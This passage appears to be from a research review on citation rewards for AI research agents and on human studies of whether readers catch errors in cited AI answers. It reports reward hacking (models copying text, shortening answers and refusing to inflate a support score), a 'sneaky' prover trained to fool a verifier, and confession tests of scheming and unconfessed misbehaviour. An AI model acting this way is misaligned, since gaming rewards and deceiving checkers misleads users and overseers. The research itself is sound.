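The obvious remedy is to let the grader see the sources. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) did this in *DR Tulu*, where they trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters. Most of the agent's reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question after searching the web. A smaller part came from the agent's citations.

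To compute the citation reward, a program extracts the claims from an answer and looks up the passages that each one cites. The first component, format, checks that the citations are real:

format = cited passages that the agent actually retrieved / all cited passages

A judge model then gives each claim c two scores. Recall, r(c), is 1 if the cited passages together fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Precision, p(c), is 1 if those passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if not. The two combine into a score for the claim, and the average over all claims goes into the reward:

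f(c) = 2 × r(c) × p(c) / (r(c) + p(c))

citation reward = 0.6 × average f + 0.4 × format

If r(c) and p(c) are both 0, f(c) is also 0. When a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one.

| Claim | r(c) | p(c) | f(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its passages fully support it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Its passages partly support it | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Its passages are relevant but don't support it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
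| It has no citation and needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It has no citation and needs none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This measure of precision is looser than the share of citations that contribute support. The judge assesses all of a claim's passages together, so adding a useless citation to a good one doesn't lower the score.

Suppose the bus report's citations are all real and only claim 7, on winter range, lacks support. The average f is 11/12, and the reward is 0.6 × 0.917 + 0.4 = 0.95. If the judge counts the figure of 250 km in the source as partial support, the reward is 0.98. Restoring the words "in mild weather" would raise it to 1. The error overturns the recommendation for the longest route, but it lowers the reward by at most 0.05 because this reward, like factual precision, gives every claim the same weight. A report whose sources support none of its claims still gets 0.4, provided the agent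 retrieved the passages it cites.

On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, training with rewards raised the agent's citation precision by 25.2 points and its recall by 20.0 points. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the citation reward. When Shao and colleagues continued one run both with and without that reward, the two versions performed about equally well. In the main run, they switched it off after 650 steps because it had stopped improving performance and the extra calls to the judge slowed training. They switched it back on at step 3,350 because citation quality had started to drop. The citation reward may do more to prevent citation quality from declining than to improve it.

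The later paper *DeepRubric* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also rewards citations, which make up a fifth of the total reward, while the rubric makes up half. If its citation score worked like DR Tulu's, correcting claim 7 would add 0.01 to a total of 1, and covering one more rubric item could easily add more. A rubric that required the bus's winter range would do far more to catch the error, but its writer would first have to realize that the recommendation depends on that range.

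### How support rewards pay for copying

A model can also raise its support score without getting better at writing supported claims, for example by copying text word for word to increase citation precision. Shao and colleagues mention this among the bad habits that new rubric items can penalize. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show how strong the incentive to copy is in *Copying Is Not Grounding*.

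They study a common reward, R, which is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker finds supported by the retrieved passages. Let ρ be the share of sentences that the model copied. Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, and s_a the share it accepts of the sentences the model wrote itself, which Pham and colleagues call authored. Copied sentences contribute ρ × s_c to the reward and authored sentences contribute (1 − ρ) × s_a, so:

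R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

As long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, each additional copied sentence raises the reward.

Suppose the checker accepts 95 percent of copied sentences and 80 percent of sentences the model writes itself. A model that copies 40 percent of its sentences has a reward of 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.86. If it copies 80 percent, the reward is 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.92. It could also reach 0.92 without copying more by raising the acceptance rate of its own sentences from 80 to 90 percent, but that means halving its error rate, which is much harder to learn than copying.

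The gap in acceptance is real. In answers from four models before this training, the checker rejected authored sentences 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. People who labeled another set of answers found 12.2 percent of authored sentences unsupported, compared with 1.9 percent of copied ones. (A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words fall within exact matches of five or more words.)

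Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. They used GRPO, one of the methods that reinforce answers scoring above their group's average. These are the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers:

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
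| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With plain GRPO, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and lost much of their content. The penalty for drifting held copying steady, but the model wrote less and refused more than twice as often. The penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model declined to answer nearly two-thirds of the questions. It also wrote far more empty sentences, which say no more than the question already implies, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The reward rose in all four runs, so a developer who watched only the reward would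 have thought they were all going well.

The last row comes from training on pairs of answers, with the better-supported answer marked as preferred. This training also increased copying, even when Pham and colleagues chose pairs in which both answers copied about equally.

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every word in an answer the same credit. It therefore rewards a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer and penalizes a well-supported one in a low-scoring answer. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, GRPO reinforced 72.0 percent of the copied ones, 75.5 percent of the authored and supported ones, and 58.8 percent of the empty ones.

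### Authored-Sentence Credit

Pham and colleagues' own method, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores sentences instead of whole answers:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same question from the same passages.
2. A sentence gets zero credit if the model copied it, if the checker accepts it on the basis of the question alone, or if the checker gives it no more than a 50 percent chance of having support in the passages.
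3. Every other sentence gets a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, where p is the checker's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.8 at p = 0.87, and 1 at p = 1.
4. The method subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in all eight answers, and divides by their standard deviation.
5. Training makes sentences with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

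Suppose one answer contains a copied sentence, an empty sentence and a supported sentence that the model wrote itself, while a second answer contains only a supported sentence that the model wrote itself. The checker accepts all four sentences, so both answers get the same ordinary reward of 100 percent. The copied and empty sentences each get a credit of 0, and the other two each get 0.8. The average and standard deviation of these credits are both 0.4. Subtracting the average from each credit and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1 for the copied and empty sentences and +1 for the other two.

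Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets. At the median of these 20 combinations, the share of authored sentences without support fell by 38 percent, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46 percent. The alternatives reduced the unsupported share by nearly as much, 31 to 36 percent, but nearly always with more copying, more refusals, or shorter or emptier answers. Authored-Sentence Credit avoided all of these in every combination.

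Human annotators also found an improvement, though a smaller one. On 250 questions answered by one of the models, they judged 33.2 percent of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8 percent after. In a separate comparison of 75 pairs of answers, annotators preferred the trained model's answer 22 times and the original model's 12 times.

Each part of the method seems necessary. Without the test for copying, Qwen3.5-9B copied more than it had before training. Without the test for empty sentences, its error rate on one set of expert questions rose from 3.7 to 7.5 percent.

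The method can reward an error like the one in claim 7, "A battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter". The sentence is in the agent's own words and adds information that isn't in the question, so it earns full credit if the checker overlooks "in winter". If the agent had copied the manufacturer's sentence, including its mild-weather condition, the claim would have been correct and easy to check but would have earned no credit. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as reliable as its checker, and that ordinary support rewards are better where readers want exact quotations. A research report probably needs quotations for the figures and the model's own words for the comparisons. The method also made models less likely to decline questions that the passages didn't answer.

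### Prover-verifier games

The rewards described so far score an answer claim by claim or sentence by sentence. Another approach rewards a model for writing a whole solution that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024).

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human judges had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before this training, but they became slower and less accurate as it went on. Their accuracy fell furthest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where checking matters most.

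The game that Kirchner and colleagues designed to prevent this has two players. The verifier is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The prover is a much larger model, with about a thousand times the computing power behind it in the main experiment, and its prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier starts afresh and learns to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of all earlier rounds.
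2. The prover learns to convince this verifier, with correct solutions when it is helpful and incorrect ones when it is sneaky.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how the verifier's score for a solution compares with the average for similar attempts. A solution that scores 0.6 above the average earns 0.6 in the helpful role if it is correct and −0.6 if it is incorrect. The signs are reversed in the sneaky role. Any solution at or below the average earns −1 in either role, so a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier earns less than an incorrect one that convinces it. A reward that put correctness first worked less well, even though it seems more sensible. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that, with that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to check the mathematics.

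Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The human judges, who took no part in the training, became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could check these as well as they could check solutions from the untrained model, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. Their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell, but that finding comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

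A verifier has to be weak enough to stand in for a human reader but strong enough to follow the argument. Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were hard for people to read.

The helpful prover was easier to check than the model trained only for correctness but got fewer answers right, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at 20 percentage points, with 60 percent accuracy for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model.

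The game would be hard to apply to research reports because it needs thousands of problems with known answers, and few research questions have known answers. The verifier would also need to read the report's sources. A mathematics solution contains everything needed to check it, but a report's errors often lie in how it used its sources. A verifier that read only the bus report, for example, would find nothing wrong with claim 7.

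### Separating the solution from its explanation

Kim and Lee propose to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the solver's answer. As in the original game, a sneaky version of the translator tries to make wrong answers convincing, so the verifier has to improve.

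On about 1,000 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translated solutions 56.9 percent. A prover trained in the ordinary game reached only 22.3 percent. The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8 percent of cases, so almost no accuracy was lost.

It isn't yet clear that the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee used no human judges and report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. The comparison with the ordinary game may also be too favorable. Their version of that game didn't let the prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could be another main cause of its low score. The models were also small and old.

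Dividing the work between a solver and a translator creates a new difficulty in tracing errors, because the translator has to reach the solver's answer but need not use the same reasoning. If the solver never used the translator's argument, correcting that argument won't change what the solver recommends next time.

### Confessions

A confession is a separate report that a model writes after its answer, leaving the answer unchanged. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking to write one on request. The confession lists the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assesses whether the answer complied with the letter and spirit of each, and mentions any uncertainties or judgment calls.

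The reward for the confession depends only on how honest a judge finds it, and doesn't affect the answer's reward. Suppose a model takes a shortcut that earns its answer a reward of 0.9, when an honest attempt would have earned 0.6. If one reward covered both the answer and the confession, the model might lose the extra 0.3 by admitting the shortcut. With separate rewards, it keeps the 0.9 whether or not it admits the shortcut, and it earns the confession reward as well if it does. This incentive depends on the truth being easier to produce than a lie that convinces the judge. Joglekar and colleagues found some support for that assumption, especially where the misbehavior was blatant.

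The tests put the model in situations designed to provoke invented facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. The model often admitted in its confession what its answer had concealed, and training improved this modestly. Averaged over the tests, it misbehaved without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehavior that went unconfessed must be higher.

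In a confession about the bus report, the agent might admit that it never found a winter test, or that it gave firm advice because the city seemed to want some. Either way, a councillor who read the confession would know to check claim 7. But the councillor would have to see the confession, whereas CREDIT and LoVeC put their disclosures in the answer. And an agent can confess only to faults it recognizes. If it overlooked the words "in mild weather", it could honestly report that all its figures come from the sources it cites.

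## Whether readers find errors in cited answers

Citations, confidence scores and confessions are useful only if readers act on them. To test whether they do, experimenters plant errors in a text.

### Planting errors

When a reader reports no errors, an experimenter who doesn't know where the errors are can't tell whether the reader missed them or there were none to find. Checking whether readers agree doesn't resolve this either. In a pilot for the DeepFact study, Huang and colleagues noticed that reviewers from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the main reviewer, which can raise agreement without making the verdicts more accurate.

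Most planted errors are small changes to real text. In one report on antibiotic resistance, Huang and colleagues swapped the names credited with two findings. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. They only had to confirm that the change had introduced an error, which is much easier than checking whether an untouched sentence is true. *FLAWS* (2025), a test of whether language models can find errors in scientific papers, has a model write errors that undermine each paper's key claims. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes errors planted in the analysis behind a statement. For a claim about users aged 45 to 70, the experimenters removed the step that selects those users.

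An experimenter can also create an error by deleting something. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI reviewers together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to nearly everything could also have scored well.

A good experiment therefore measures how many errors readers find, how many true claims they wrongly flag, and how long they take. It also records which claims they flag. A councillor might reject the bus report because they doubt its claim about noise, which is true. Someone who recorded only the rejection would wrongly conclude that the councillor had found the error about winter range.

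### How the share of errors changes the score

Many studies combine errors found and false alarms into one accuracy figure. Let s be the share of claims that are false, H the share of false claims that a reader flags, and F the share of true claims that the reader flags:

accuracy = s × H + (1 − s) × (1 − F)

Here are three invented readers, each tested on two sets of claims:

| Reader | H | F | Accuracy if 4 in 5 claims are false | Accuracy if 1 in 12 is false |
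|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 20% | 72% | 79% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 80% | 8% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 20% | 92% |

Only the careful reader can tell true claims from false ones, but on each set a reader who isn't trying scores higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F, avoids this problem. It is 75 percent for the careful reader and 50 percent for the other two.

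A reader's flags are also less reliable when fewer claims are false. The careful reader's flags are correct 93 percent of the time when four in five claims are false, but only 24 percent of the time when one in 12 is false, as in the bus report. Readers may also become less watchful if they rarely come across errors.

A warning that the text contains errors could make people check more carefully or just make them more suspicious. Suppose it raises the careful reader's H from 70 to 85 percent and F from 20 to 45 percent. The reader finds more errors, but balanced accuracy falls from 75 to 70 percent. An experimenter needs to compare warned and unwarned readers on both rates to see which effect a warning has.

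### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

The readers in the DeepFact study had several advantages. Huang and colleagues recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions on topics they knew well, and three research agents wrote reports in response. From each agent, the student chose the report they felt most confident checking. Pay averaged about $30 an hour, and students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive the full amount.

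Each student judged about 40 claims per report. About a quarter were hidden tests, either altered sentences or true statements with a clear citation. The planned ratio was four false test claims to every true one. The final test set contains 15 reports, which implies only five students at three reports per student. Its 621 claims include 143 test claims, of which 120 are false and 23 are true.

Working without an AI agent, the students correctly judged 87 of the 143 test claims (60.8 percent). They would have scored 84 percent by calling every test claim unsupported, or 80 percent under the planned ratio of unsupported to supported claims. But they couldn't tell which claims were tests, and only 27 percent of the real claims turned out to be unsupported, so calling every claim unsupported would have made most of their verdicts on real claims wrong.

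Huang and colleagues don't report errors found and false alarms separately, but their totals give a range for each. The students found 64 of the 120 planted errors (53 percent) if they judged all 23 true claims correctly, and 87 (73 percent) if they judged all 23 incorrectly. They therefore missed between 33 and 56 errors, while reporting high confidence in their verdicts.

This study measures only P(recognize), the chance that a reader who reaches an error recognizes it, because the students had to judge every claim on a list. Long sessions may have lowered the recognition rate, since reviewers in the pilot did worse as they worked through a report. Still, specialists recognized 53 to 73 percent of the errors, which suggests that ordinary readers would miss many even if pointed to the right sentence.

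### What raised the specialists' accuracy

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. When its verdict differed from the student's, the student compared the two rationales and kept the one with better evidence. The students did this three times, with a stronger agent each time. This table's range for errors found is again calculated from the totals.

| Round | Agent | Accuracy on test claims | Planted errors found | Claims needing the students' attention |
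|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 53–73% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 77–96% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 83–100% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 89–100% | 182 |

The students clearly found more errors with the agents' help, because the lowest possible figure for round 1 is above the highest possible figure for round 0. But until round 2, they scored no higher than they would have by calling every test claim unsupported.

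Much of the first gain came from the agent. In round 1, the agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 test claims, or 73 percent, so students who copied its verdicts would have gained 12 of the 20 percentage points. The other 8 came from choosing well between the agent's verdict and their own. Students switched in 32 of the 40 cases where only the agent had been right, and kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 where only they had been right. Both were wrong about another 16 claims, where no disagreement alerted the student to the mistake.

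No group rechecked the claims without an agent, so it is unclear how much the students would have improved just by seeing the claims again. The later rounds are even harder to interpret because the agents were stronger, the students had seen many of the claims several times, and from round 2 they also wrote their own rationales when they changed a verdict.

Some evidence suggests that comparing rationales is useful in itself. When Huang and colleagues had agents instead of students judge disputes, the verdicts were more accurate in every pairing than those of the agent under review. But stronger agents probably explain much of the later gain. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 scored 87.2 percent by itself on the full set of claims, although that figure may be inflated because students had accepted some of its proposals when setting the final labels.

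Final accuracy also depended on how much the students checked. Huang and colleagues estimated from the recorded decisions that it would have been 76.2 percent if students had settled only a random quarter of the disputes in each round.

### The errors that ordinary readers notice

In 2023, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues tested whether online workers noticed problems in short answers (*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, 2024). They wrote four versions of an answer to each of ten questions: correct with a valid source, correct with no source, false with an invalid source, and false with no source. One false answer recommended Penedès in Spain to a hiker who likes Malbec, although nobody produces Malbec there, and linked to a real page about wine tours in the region.

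The errors were meant to be easy to detect, and the 96 workers were free to open the links, but they rated the false answers about as factually correct as the true ones. The paper's statistics show a difference that is significant but negligible in size, although its text reports none. Missing or invalid sources didn't reduce the workers' confidence either.

In a companion experiment, 27 workers did notice when an answer covered only one side of a topic, and they rated such answers lower for diversity and balance. For example, one answer about Watergate described the damage to President Nixon's reputation but not its later partial recovery.

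One-sidedness is easier to see because readers often know that a debate has another side, whereas they need to know about Spanish wine to doubt the advice about Penedès. The workers also had to rate diversity and balance, which may have led them to look for what was missing. So the result doesn't mean people are good at noticing omissions in general. The bus report, for example, lacks a winter range test, but nothing in its text makes that gap obvious.

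### Citations and trust

Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they don't read the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations from a web search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw citations picked at random from those for other people's questions.

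Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, so people seem to have noticed something about the quality of the citations.

Participants checked citations for 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. Checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its web address. Trust was lower when people checked, possibly because they checked answers they already doubted or because what they saw gave them doubts. Checked answers with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A quick look at the address may be enough to remove the extra trust that random citations add.

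This experiment measured trust, not whether people found errors, and higher trust is reasonable if the answer is right. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, which did include planted errors, participants similarly tended to rate statements as more accurate when they came with citations.

### Whether sources and explanations help people reject wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Their 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered it correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both,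 or neither.

| What Theta showed | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Research reports usually give both explanations and sources. With both, people rejected wrong answers only slightly more often than with the answer alone, and they were more confident in their final choices. When Theta was wrong, average confidence rose from 4.92 out of 7 with the answer alone to 5.61 with both.

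The best format depends on how often the model is wrong. In this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, overall accuracy was slightly higher with sources alone (52.6 percent) than with sources and an explanation (51.5 percent). If only one answer in ten were wrong and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be 69 percent with sources alone and 74 percent with an explanation added. The explanation would then raise overall accuracy even though it made people worse at catching errors. But people might behave differently when errors are rarer, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested this by varying the share of wrong answers.

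Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants were correct 30.3 percent of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself, compared with 16.7 percent when it was consistent, so most answers were wrong even with the contradiction on the screen. Because only three explanations contained contradictions, differences between the questions could account for part of the gap.

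When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a source still gave the wrong answer. They were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't open one. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so participants could probably have found the correct information in them. Across all the answers with sources, people clicked on at least one source 25.8 percent of the time, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked.

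Getting people to click would probably solve only part of the problem. With sources present, participants gave the right answer about 27 percent of the time when Theta was wrong. If everyone had clicked and done as well as those who chose to, the figure would have been 37 percent. Even that may be too high, because people who choose to click may be more careful in other ways.

### Changing where the citations appear

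Changing the layout can make people look at sources more, but not necessarily read them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people used a chatbot to write short essays on policy questions, such as whether the US should provide universal health care. The chatbot showed its sources in one of four ways: in a collapsed list, on cards that appeared when people hovered over a citation, on cards at the end of each answer, or on cards in a sidebar.

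| Layout | Times people moved the mouse over a card | Times they read a source | Total seconds reading sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expandable list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Cards on hover | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Cards at the end | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Cards in a sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

*The figures are averages per person.*

People passed over many more cards in the sidebar than in the expandable list, but they read sources less often with the sidebar. Layout had no significant effect on trust, and essays in all four groups had about the same number of citations. The task encouraged people to use sources, since everyone watched a video on how to access them and had to cite at least four. Yet they spent about a minute or less reading sources in a study that took a median of 23 minutes.

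A language model also scored the essays for critical thinking. When the chatbot gave few citations, people with the sidebar scored lower than those with the expandable list. This gap narrowed as the number of citations grew and, by the published coefficients, reversed at roughly 18. Participants saw about 26 citations on average. A persistent list of sources may therefore be more useful in a long report than in a short answer. He and Liu planted no errors, so we can't tell from their results whether any of the layouts would help readers find one.

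### How often people open citations in everyday use

The best data on everyday use come from Google's AI Overviews, the short summaries above search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a page had a summary, people clicked on a cited source in about 1 percent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 percent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session in 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the type of search and for differences between people, but the study can't show that the summaries caused them.

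The true rate of clicking on citations may be somewhat higher than 1 percent. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, a report on the same data, explains that the researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary. They also collected the summaries in April, by which time some links could have changed.

Surveys give a different impression. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 US respondents said they check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online resources. This doesn't necessarily contradict the browsing data, because people can compare an answer with other websites without clicking on its citations. But they may also overstate how often they check.

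How often people check also depends heavily on the setting:

| Setting | What counted as checking | How often people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday Google searches (Chapekis and colleagues) | Clicking on a cited source | About 1% of visits |
| Experiment on trust (Ding and colleagues) | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers |
| Online experiment with Theta (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking on a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
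| Sessions in which people thought aloud (Kim and colleagues) | Clicking on a source | 63.8% |

The last row comes from a preliminary study in which 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher. Being observed may have made them more careful, and they were also using a different system. Experiments probably overstate how often people check short answers in private. The Google figure may be too low for research reports, because the median summary was 67 words long and many searches matter little to the person making them. A councillor deciding whether to buy a fleet of buses has far more reason to open a source.

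## Which aids help readers find errors

Most readers don't open sources on their own, so designers have tried to build some of the checking into the answer. An interface could show a councillor any of the following beside claim 7, which says that a battery bus runs 250 km on one charge in winter.

| Aid | What the councillor might see beside claim 7 |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The manufacturer's sentence, which gives 250 km in mild weather |
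| Verdict | "Supported" or "Not supported" |
| Confidence | A score for the claim, or shading on doubtful words |
| Structure | A list of what the recommendation requires, with a check mark or a cross for each item |
| Critique | An objection, such as "Source 2 has no winter figure" |

Seeing the manufacturer's sentence helps the councillor even if the software has overlooked the words "in winter", because the councillor can read the condition directly. In that case, the software's verdict, score or check mark will reflect the same mistake. An aid can also make readers more confident without making them more accurate, so it matters how confident they are when they miss an error.

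### Evidence with and without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared several of these aids. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, which skilled raters had labeled accurate or inaccurate. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

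The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly. The 475 online workers who judged them without help averaged 75.1 percent, and their majority vote was correct for 80.6 percent. But the AI did much worse where its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was correct 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the workers' majority vote. Letting people decide those 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

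Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of workers different kinds of help with the low-confidence sentences, while a tenth group had none. Each group had about 72 people. Only one kind of help clearly raised average accuracy, from 69.3 to 73.3 percent. It consisted of search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. The other kinds often helped when the AI's verdict was right but did harm, or no good, when it was wrong:

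| What the workers saw | Their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Their accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% without help) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
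| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |

When workers saw only the quotations, they benefited from the AI's searching without adopting its conclusions. The gain could be four points or six, because the published figures for right and wrong verdicts imply that workers without help averaged about 67 percent, not 69.3. With nine groups compared against the same baseline, a gain this clear (p = 0.023) would also appear by chance about one time in ten even if no aid worked, unless the p-value already accounts for the number of comparisons.

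In a further round, 264 workers saw the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was correct for 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. This raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3 percent. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because workers from earlier rounds could take part again. When Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool, workers without help averaged 82.7 percent on the full set, up from 75.1 percent, and the combined system reached 90.3 percent. By then the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made workers less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62 percent cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the results, so the system may do slightly worse on new ones.

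About three-quarters of the wrong verdicts left in the best version of the combined system were on sentences that no worker judged for it. The AI gave about 236 wrong verdicts in all, and about 111 of them were on the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, which the AI gave with higher confidence, remained in the combined system.

Search results alone made no difference in this study, but *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that they can help. Its 560 participants each rated the accuracy of nine answers to general questions. Three answers were true, three contained minor errors and three contained major ones. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves, starting from a ready-made query. Both groups with search results rated the false answers as less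 accurate than the first group did. People who ran their own search also rated true answers as more accurate and were more confident in their judgments. That confidence may be justified, since their ratings separated true from false answers better.

The studies' results may differ because DeepMind's workers received sentences that an AI with a search engine had been unsure about, while the top search results often settle a general question. Nahar and colleagues also ran a new search on the question instead of showing the sources cited in the answer. This could matter for the bus report, where sources 2, 4 and 5 all rest on the same test. A new search for the winter range of battery buses might find a test the agent never read.

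### Confidence at three levels of detail

Confidence scores could direct readers to the weak part of an answer, and finer-grained scores should do this more precisely. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a search panel beside it.

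Four groups read the same answers. The first saw no confidence information, and the second saw a single confidence bar for the whole answer. The third saw a diagram with a separate score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it. The fourth saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model had assigned it.

| Confidence display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
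|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No difference in overall accuracy was statistically significant. Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, but people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, while others called it visual noise.

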